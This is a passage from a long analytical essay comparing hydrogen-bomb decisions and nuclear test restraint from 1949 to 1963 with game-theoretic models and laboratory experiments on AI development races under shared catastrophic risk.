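In 1949, Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to tell the world that the United States thought it wrong to develop the Super, and to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build one. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect any test that broke the pledge. They also thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if someone did produce or use a Super. Fermi said at Oppenheimer's hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

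The idea relied on a technical point, accepted by all eight advisers, that only an actual test could show whether a design worked. A country might cheat by working on a design in secret, but it could not trust the weapon without exploding one. The Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, and they could expect to detect a far larger explosion in the same way.

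Bundy develops the proposal into a ban on thermonuclear tests, under which neither government would set off a fusion explosion large enough to leave traces in the atmosphere beyond its borders. In 1946 the United States had proposed an elaborate international authority to control atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected ever more sharply. A test ban, by contrast, would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Theoretical work could also have continued, which would have made it easier to catch up if the other side cheated.

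The pledge was a better answer to the futility argument than unconditional renunciation, because it offered the Soviet Union something in exchange for holding back. It also required less trust than it might seem to. If Stalin had signed and then cheated, his first large fusion test would have revealed it, and the Americans would have been in roughly the position York describes, starting late but with a much larger arsenal. York's argument about the third premise therefore also implies a limit on what the United States would have lost if it had offered the pledge and been deceived.

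The two governments would have had trouble agreeing on what counted as a violation. The advisers strongly favoured testing boosters, which involve fusion, and a strict version of Bundy's ban would have ruled some of them out. Joe 4 would have been even harder to classify. It used fusion but had a smaller yield than King, a fission bomb, so the Soviet government could have called it an improved atomic bomb. The Americans would then have had to choose between ignoring the test and starting their own programme. Stalin might also have refused the offer, and Bundy does not claim otherwise. Sakharov's judgement suggests that Stalin would at least have suspected a trick.

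Nobody put the proposal to Stalin, because nobody presented it to Truman. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. The advisers had agreed to keep their report secret, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters. The staff of Truman's three-man committee never studied the proposal either. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

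Secrecy left even senior officials poorly informed. Kennan, then the State Department's chief planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could hardly judge whether they were enough. Bundy thinks Truman made the right decision on the evidence before him, but that his advisers had given him a false choice between renouncing the weapon unilaterally and building it as fast as possible.

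The opportunity lasted until the first true thermonuclear test. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had advised Roosevelt during the war, privately urged Acheson to block the test. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. No one asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement, and the test, code-named Mike, went ahead that November.

### The opponents and the weapon

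Several of the scientists who had opposed the Super later helped to develop it. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that Fermi was the first person he tried to recruit, and that Fermi told him he hoped the bomb would not work. Fermi took part in the research anyway, as did Bethe, who led 12 physicists in a public appeal against using hydrogen bombs first in a war. Bethe had also proposed King as a substitute for the Super, but it became a backup instead. Each man faced a smaller version of the futility argument, since the laboratory would clearly continue without him. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had worked on the missile gap, believed that his own father, a factory designer, was the only person who left the programme in protest. His father kept the reason secret.

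The committee's report is among the best evidence in the nuclear record that fear of a catastrophe led experts to recommend restraint. The committee wrote it at the time, in secret, with no need to impress the public. But its members also had other reasons, and they wrote that their views "stem in large part from the technical nature of the super". Making its tritium would have used reactor capacity that could otherwise produce plutonium. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Commission after Lilienthal, estimated that an attempt might have meant forgoing between 20 and 80 plutonium bombs and still have failed. Conant also thought that the Super would distract the country from the conventional forces it needed.

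Oppenheimer's change of mind gives some idea of how much each of these reasons mattered. He told the hearing that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue against wanting the weapon even if it worked. The 1951 design, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The bomb was no less dangerous by then, and if anything more so, because it was now likely to work. His fear of it was enough to support a recommendation against building it only while the design looked doubtful.

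That conclusion needs some caution because Oppenheimer was defending himself in 1954 against charges that included having opposed the hydrogen bomb, so he had reason to make his opposition sound technical and temporary. In an exchange printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said the committee had made clear to the Commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The government's lawyer then reminded him that the annex he had signed said a super bomb "should never be produced", and he had to agree that it opposed the whole programme. But only nine days before signing the annex in October 1949, he had called it "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Bundy suspects that disgust at Strauss and Teller's lobbying had pushed him into a more sweeping position than he really held.

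Oppenheimer also told the hearing that his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had become strong when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. By 1951 he thought the country had to make the hydrogen bomb, and that the remaining problem was what to do with it afterwards.

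## What models and experiments say about racing under a shared danger

The argument that persuaded Truman assumed the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. Researchers have since written mathematical models of races in which the winner may cause a catastrophe, most of them with AI in mind. A few researchers have also had volunteers compete in simplified races. In many of the models, a large danger makes mutual restraint possible but not certain, because each party still has to believe the other will hold back.

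### A constructed example

The following race and its numbers are invented for illustration. Two parties are developing the same technology. Winning is worth 100 to each, losing to the rival is worth 20, and a catastrophe, which would strike both, is worth 0. Each party chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. A careful winner runs no risk of catastrophe, while a fast winner causes one with probability d. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one is fast, it wins.

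Two careful parties can each expect 60, the average of 100 for winning and 20 for losing. A party that goes fast against a careful rival is sure to win but survives only with probability 1 − d, so it can expect 100 × (1 − d). That is more than 60 only if d is below 0.4. If winning is worth W and losing is worth L, the limit on d is (W − L) / 2W.

Against a fast rival, a careful party loses and can expect 20 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of catastrophe, while a fast party can expect 60 × (1 − d). Because the rival will take the risk anyway, the party's choice affects only who wins if the world survives. The danger therefore reduces both figures in the same proportion, and going fast is the better choice at any d below 1.

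| Outcome for one party | Expected value | If d = 0.2 | If d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 100 × (1 − d) | 80 | 50 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 20 × (1 − d) | 16 | 10 |
| Both fast | 60 × (1 − d) | 48 | 30 |

With d at 0.2, each party does better by going fast whatever the other does, yet both end up with 48 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With d at 0.5, each party does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. This is an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both careful or both fast, which neither party can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

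A greater danger therefore adds a safe outcome without removing the dangerous one. It also reduces the trust that restraint requires. With d at 0.5, a party should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. With d at 0.8, the rival need only be more than one-sixth likely to be careful. But if each party is convinced that the other will go fast, both will go fast, however much they fear the danger.

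Hostility has the opposite effect. If losing is worth −20, the limit on d rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so a danger of 0.5 no longer deters anyone. A value below zero means the party prefers a catastrophe to a rival's victory. Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery to gambling with mankind's survival implies the opposite ranking, but even someone who shared it would go fast here if he was sure the Germans were doing so.

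The model has so far assumed that two fast parties are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that one fast party causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2 and that two together raise the risk. Holding back against a fast rival then has an expected value of 16 (20 × 0.8), which is better than racing only if the joint risk exceeds about 0.73. Going fast against a careful rival is still worth 80, so above 0.73 the stable outcomes have one party racing and the other holding back. Each party would prefer to be the one that races. If losing is worth −20 rather than 20, racing against a fast rival is better than holding back even at a joint risk of 1.

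### Which dangers make restraint stable

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to reclassify the AI race from one game to the other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They start from a prisoner's dilemma that they think describes how supporters of racing see the situation. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone.

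Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the figure for mutual racing to 1, because haste would increase several catastrophic risks, and the figure for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not achieve lasting dominance. For instance, a rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the computers that run it. They conclude that with these figures racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

On these figures, however, racing is never the worse choice. Against a restrained rival, a party gets 3 either way, and against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The figures would support restraint more strongly if the value of racing alone also reflected the danger, as it does in the constructed example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation would bring further benefits and that racing may convince a rival that it has to race too. They decline to say what a country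 should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They also cite Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) for the point that if governments believe the first AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, a government that is losing has a reason to start a war before the race ends.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that is currently safe, called the safety threshold, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research advances. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, there is no risk.

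A firm's profit grows in proportion to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from the rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so that equal progress benefits both. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster threatens two firms that race from the threshold:

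- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms prefer mutual racing and gain nothing by agreeing to pace. The higher limit, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Such a firm loses α in profit growth for every unit of capability it gives up, because the rival does not slow down in return. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

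The middle range corresponds to the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 in which one firm has a small lead. If the rival always races, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3448 from racing too, and 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. The leader therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5 per cent. If it expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, it would pace too, because doing so would lead to permanent safety.

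The highest range has no counterpart in the constructed example, where moving fast is always the better response to a fast rival. There, a party that holds back only lets its rival take the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. A futility argument like the one that persuaded Truman is therefore weaker for a party with a clear lead. When two firms are level, neither can gain this period of safety by stopping alone, because the other immediately becomes the leader.

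Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is more likely when firms are patient, because patient firms give more weight to the growing danger later in the race. They count only lost profits as the cost of disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Safety research and the number of competitors

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, one of its results is that investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

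In the constructed example, suppose d is 0.5 and both parties are careful, so the risk of catastrophe is zero. Researchers then find a way to reduce the danger of a fast programme to 0.3. That is below the limit of 0.4, so each party now does better by going fast, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 30 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, but they mean a different kind of progress, a faster rise in the threshold above which development is hazardous. This lets firms that pace advance more quickly, so they gain less by racing. A lower hazard above the threshold makes racing more attractive in their model too. Safety research therefore helps most when it increases what careful developers can do, and it is most likely to backfire when it only makes recklessness less dangerous.

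The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a government would reduce the danger by restricting firms' resources.

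In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe, when the standard theory of investment predicts that people will delay a project whose outcome is very uncertain. Tan models this as a game in which each side tries to move before the other. In the constructed example, one reason waiting may lose its appeal is that a party that waits gives up its chance of winning but still faces the danger its rival creates.

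### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

The best-known model of such races is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Surprisingly, more information can make a race more dangerous in this model. As Emery, Park and Trager describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

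*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) lists the three conditions that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The danger of full knowledge is easiest to see with two teams. Their enmity is the share of a victory's value that a team loses when its rival wins instead. In the constructed example, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20, so the enmity is 0.8.

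The model's rules then imply that the stronger team can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it went higher, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.8 allows complete safety and a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. With no lead, both teams cut safety to zero and a disaster is certain. Teams that don't know they are evenly matched have less reason to cut safety to zero.

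Emery and colleagues object that this result depends on extreme assumptions. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Real races involve luck, so a team that cuts safety a little improves its chances only a little. When Emery and colleagues vary how decisive a small advantage is, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is worse than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In more uncertain races, public knowledge is often safer, because although rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners, those who learn that they are far apart compete less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of the article, describes more decisive races as "usually more dangerous".

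The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous when overall safety depends partly on the losers, because losers tend to be the less capable teams, which take fewer precautions, and because each team has an incentive to rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

Emery and colleagues illustrate their argument with the atomic bomb, writing that Teller privately urged the American government to delay it so that physicists could do more tests and calculations. The Berkeley theorists did ask for calculations, but the surviving accounts of that summer do not show Teller asking for a delay. The missile gap is a better historical test. The Americans learned in 1961 that they were far ahead but did not slow down, which counts slightly against the model and suggests a government that discovers a large lead may decide to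 keep it.

Accounts also differ on how the gap between rivals affects the risk. Hatz writes that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. Emery and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Both descriptions could be right. In the later version, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable. A moderately hostile state that is behind is therefore most dangerous when it catches up.

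When rivals can watch each other over time and respond, accurate information can lead them to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot start again. If news about the rival is very unreliable, a firm that stops cannot count on the other noticing soon enough to stop too. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the news is accurate enough, both firms eventually stop in every stable outcome. Each would still prefer to stop second, and may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

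Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, shows how long a firm could hide its progress before pacing broke down. Companies often use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a faster programme only after a delay. In the model, each firm paces until it sees that the other has stopped pacing, and then both race. A firm that secretly races during a delay of length L gains a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps after the rival finds out.

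Fudenberg and Koh give an equation for the longest delay in news that pacing can survive. With the earlier figures for α, β and g, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, a hazard of 0.6 allows a delay of about 0.09 times the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. A hazard of 0.9 allows about 0.61 times that period. Greater danger lets the firms tolerate more secrecy because racing is worth less even with a head start. Pacing survives any delay when the hazard is above the higher limit of 1, but even instant news would not sustain it when the hazard is below the lower limit of 0.5.

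These papers disagree less than they seem to, because they deal with different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how capable everyone is and then make a single choice, so they cannot later reward caution or punish cheating. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn what their rival has done and can respond. Knowing that a rival is holding back generally supports restraint, while knowing only that the rival is close behind may undermine it. A published ranking of AI systems mostly shows how close rivals are.

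Reliable knowledge may also be hard to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead.

### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online raced in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round,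 so the average was nine.

In each round, a participant earned 2.4 units of experimental money for playing Unsafe against Safe, 2 when both played Unsafe, 1 when both played Safe, and 0.6 for playing Safe against Unsafe. The winner of the race received a prize of 100 units, which the pair shared if they tied. But a winner or tied player who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had played Unsafe.

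The incentives resemble those in the constructed example. The table shows what a participant could expect from making the same choice in every round of an average race.

| Choice throughout | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
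| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

For players who never changed their choice, Unsafe was better at 10 per cent risk whatever the rival did, and two Unsafe players did slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the race was an assurance game. Participants could change their choices, which makes the full game more complicated, but the table shows how much two players could gain by both choosing Safe at the higher risks.

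Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Many still played Unsafe at 90 per cent, although playing Unsafe throughout against a rival who did the same was worth only about 1.4 units more than playing Safe throughout.

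The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a pair were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe. This fits an assurance game, in which people do what they expect the other side to do. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove cause and effect.

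The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

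A more basic limitation is that the setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model from the same line of research, also treats the risk as personal. Under a shared danger, even a careful loser can die in the winner's catastrophe. In the constructed example, if a catastrophe hurt only the fast winner that caused it, holding back against a fast rival would be the better choice once d exceeded 0.8, but it never is when the danger is shared. People facing a shared danger may therefore be even less willing to hold back alone than they were in this experiment.

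Other experiments have included a shared loss but no race. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students 40 euros each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If a group failed to collect 120 euros, its members risked losing all the money they had kept. When the probability of loss was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did.

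A student who paid half the money was sure to keep 20 euros. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect 4 euros at the highest risk, 20 at the middle risk and 36 at the lowest. The students' behaviour roughly followed these incentives, which suggests that fear of a shared loss can produce restraint when the loss is very likely. Even so, half the groups failed when the risk was 90 per cent.

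Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people do not know how much restraint is enough. When players knew the threshold for disaster, most groups cooperated to stay on the safe side of it, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Each player could hope that contributing slightly less would make no difference, which turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

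This result is a problem for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see the safety threshold. AI developers have no agreed way to locate such a threshold, so they may find it harder to pace themselves than the model's firms do.

Neither of these shared-loss experiments rewarded participants for getting ahead of the others. A student who paid too little kept some money but gained no power over the other five, and nobody had to worry that restraint would let an enemy win. The temptation to defect was therefore much weaker than in an arms race. The participants also played for small sums, and a government that feared extinction might behave differently.

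## Fallout, test limits and nuclear winter

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had only calculations to go on, whereas fallout made people visibly ill. The history of nuclear testing gives some support to the idea that visible harm restrains a racing party more than calculated harm. In 1963, nine years after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons above ground. But they went on testing underground, and the two largest powers did so more often than before.

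### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb's designers had left lithium-7 out of their model.

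The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* states that 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers thought the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that lithium-7 also turned into tritium, much faster than they expected, and nearly tripled the yield.

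Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, argue that this error worsened what happened to the islanders but did not cause it. The designers had told the test's scientific leaders two weeks earlier that 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. A later test of 7 megatons produced a cloud almost as high and wide as Bravo's, so a bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the inhabited atolls. The wind did not suddenly change either, although Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that it had. The forecast for the winds that mattered was wrong by only about 10 degrees. The bomb had blown much of a coral reef into the sky, and the larger pieces came down within hours.

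Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The Americans evacuated 28 of their own servicemen and 236 of these islanders, who had to wait about two days. The 23 men on the Japanese boat *Lucky Dragon* had been fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area. They received an estimated 290 roentgens, about 74 times the limit for the Commission's staff. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have aggravated. The American government paid his widow about $2,800.

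The organisers considered fallout before the tests and put four of the series' six bombs on barges, partly to reduce debris. Dropping the bombs from aircraft would have reduced it far more, but they rejected this because it would have spoiled their measurements and because the only bomber that could carry such heavy bombs would have had to take off near Honolulu. Bravo was on land because it was the most heavily instrumented test of the series. The predicted danger therefore led to some precautions but did not outweigh the need for data.

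Seeing the harm did not change their priorities much either. On 27 March, while doctors in Japan were treating the fishermen, the Americans exploded an 11-megaton bomb. They completed the series in May, and every test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, the worst-affected of the inhabited atolls. The scientific leaders did cancel the test of one bomb, already assembled on the site, that might have had the highest yield of any American test. One of them, Alvin Graves, said there was too little justification for such an explosion. But Bravo's success had just made the bomb's design obsolete, which is enough to explain the decision without any fear of fallout.

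### Protest, and the Joint Chiefs' reply

The accident became public after the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port on 14 March. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. In April, representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests near their homes or, failing that, to require better precautions and compensation. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable" but said the tests served peace and security. The military enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the military had drawn the original boundary mainly to keep foreign observers away, and it searched a separate wedge of ocean downwind for ships before and after each test. But its radar and spotter planes had not detected the *Lucky Dragon*.

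On 30 April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a moratorium. They believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons by an unknown margin, and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. The political benefit would be brief, they wrote, "whereas the military disadvantages would be far-reaching". Pictures of injured fishermen could not refute this argument, which was much the same as the one the Chiefs had made to Truman in 1950.

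### The Soviet warning of 1954

On 12 March 1954, the day after news broke that Bravo had forced evacuations, Soviet prime minister Georgi Malenkov said in a speech that a war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. According to TIME's *The Cold War*, Soviet citizens had previously heard that a new war would destroy only capitalism.

Soviet physicists were privately giving their leaders the same warning, according to Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Igor Kurchatov and three other senior scientists in the nuclear programme drafted an article, which their minister sent to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, on 1 April. They wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe, mainly through radioactive poisoning, and called for a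 complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. The minister proposed publishing the article under other scientists' names, but somebody in the leadership, presumably Khrushchev or the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, stopped it.

Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov probably knew the physicists' views before he gave his speech. That is plausible, but the physicists' draft mentions the *Lucky Dragon*, so they must have finished it after he spoke. He could also have drawn his conclusion from the foreign news.

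Malenkov soon had to retract his statement. After criticism from Khrushchev and Molotov at a party meeting in April, he announced that the Soviet Union would crush any nuclear attack and that capitalism would collapse. His rivals raised the subject again when they removed him the following winter. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a transcript of the meeting that condemned him, Molotov complains that the physicist Joliot-Curie and the leader of the Italian communists had repeated the same "gibberish". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records Khrushchev reading out the party's decree on 8 February 1955. According to the decree, talk of the end of civilisation would make people passive and so help enemies who hoped to win by frightening them.

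The criticism has some logic, because if one side in a confrontation admits that war would destroy everyone, the other may expect it to give way. A leader may therefore have reason to hide his fear even when it is well founded. But the decree also blamed Malenkov for poor administration, the state of agriculture, his views on Germany and his friendship with the executed police chief Lavrenti Beria. His remark about civilisation gave his rivals a convenient charge in a struggle for power, and he might well have lost his post without it.

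Khrushchev soon adopted much of the view he had condemned. At a summit in July 1955, his defence minister told President Eisenhower that he personally favoured abolishing atomic and hydrogen weapons, and the next year the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok credit the physicists with much of this change. They may be right, but the change concerned whether fighting a war was wise, and it did not slow the weapons programme. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, with Kurchatov still in charge of the science. The episode therefore fails the first of the three tests, because the programme showed no restraint that fear could explain.

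### Sakharov's estimate and the moratorium

Early in 1957, Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov to write about the radiation from so-called clean bombs, which get most of their energy from fusion and leave little of the debris that fission produces. Even a clean bomb releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years. Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would claim about 10,000 victims over several thousand years.

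Sakharov's figure depends on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation does proportionate harm, which scientists still dispute. Nobody could identify the victims, because their illnesses would look like everyone else's. The harm from fallout was therefore only partly visible. Anyone could see the fishermen's burns, but nearly all of Sakharov's victims could be counted only by calculation.

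The estimate also suggests that Kurchatov's group exaggerated in 1954. A hundred bombs as large as Bravo would total 1,500 megatons and cause about 15 million victims of worldwide radiation, in addition to the people killed by blast, fire and local fallout. That toll would be terrible, but far short of the end of all life.

Khrushchev announced a Soviet halt to testing on 31 March 1958. He approved Sakharov's articles for publication that summer, and Soviet journals distributed them abroad in several languages. He may have been worried about radiation, as Smirnov and Zubok suggest, but the timing also suited the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests when the Americans and the British were about to begin theirs. The Americans and the British went ahead, and the Soviets resumed in the autumn. All three countries stopped only in November 1958, while treaty talks were under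 way in Geneva.

The pause lasted almost three years, although no agreement required it. Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn. Sakharov sent him a note objecting that new tests would endanger the negotiations and world peace. Khrushchev told him to stay out of politics, and Sakharov went back to work. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States did so two weeks later.

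Of the episodes so far, the moratorium comes closest to passing the tests. All three governments could have continued testing, and while they were deciding, both sides gave fallout as a reason to stop. The third test is harder, because the Soviets gave up little with their announcement of March 1958, which also made good propaganda. But the pause that followed was a real sacrifice, because the laboratories had new designs waiting. In 1962 the Americans carried out 96 tests and the Soviets 79, more than either did in any other year. Fear of fallout probably explains part of the pause, though much of that fear was the public's, and the governments were responding to it. The restraint was also conditional, so it ended as soon as one side resumed testing.

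### Half of a 100-megaton bomb

The largest of the new Soviet tests was the Tsar Bomba, on 30 October 1961. Two of its designers, Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, write in the Wilson Center bulletin that it could have yielded 100 megatons fully loaded. The designers tested it at 50, leaving out a large amount of uranium that the fusion neutrons would have split to supply most of the missing energy. As a result, 97 per cent of the energy came from fusion.

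This greatly reduced the fallout. Fission supplied three per cent of the 50-megaton yield, or 1.5 megatons. Another 50 megatons from uranium would have increased the fission debris more than 30-fold. The bomb also exploded 4,000 metres up, and its fireball did not touch the ground, so it caused much less local contamination than Bravo, which had less than a third of its yield.

The designers could have gone on to 100 megatons but chose not to. This was restraint of a sort, but fear of fallout was only one of several reasons for it, and perhaps not the main one. Adamsky and Smirnov say that Soviet scientists wanted to minimize the radioactive effects, but they were writing 33 years later about their own bomb. Khrushchev gave a different explanation at the time, telling a party congress that with a full-sized explosion "we might knock out all our windows". The smaller blast was also safer for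 the bomber's crew. Above all, the reduction sacrificed very little, because the bomb had no military use and a test at half yield was enough to show that the design would work at 100 megatons and to frighten other governments.

Three years before the test, Sakharov published a figure that implied about 500,000 eventual victims from a 50-megaton explosion, though it was an average and would not fit every bomb equally well. He knew better than almost anyone what the explosion might do, yet he helped to carry it out and co-wrote the final design report with four others. Adamsky and Smirnov say that he wanted to show the world how inhuman such a weapon was. His memoirs give a less noble account, in which he worked as hard as he could to get the most out of the tests once his objection had failed.

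### The treaty of 1963

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to check for underground tests.

The approximate numbers of tests, leaving out the joint tests that the United States carried out with Britain, show what changed.

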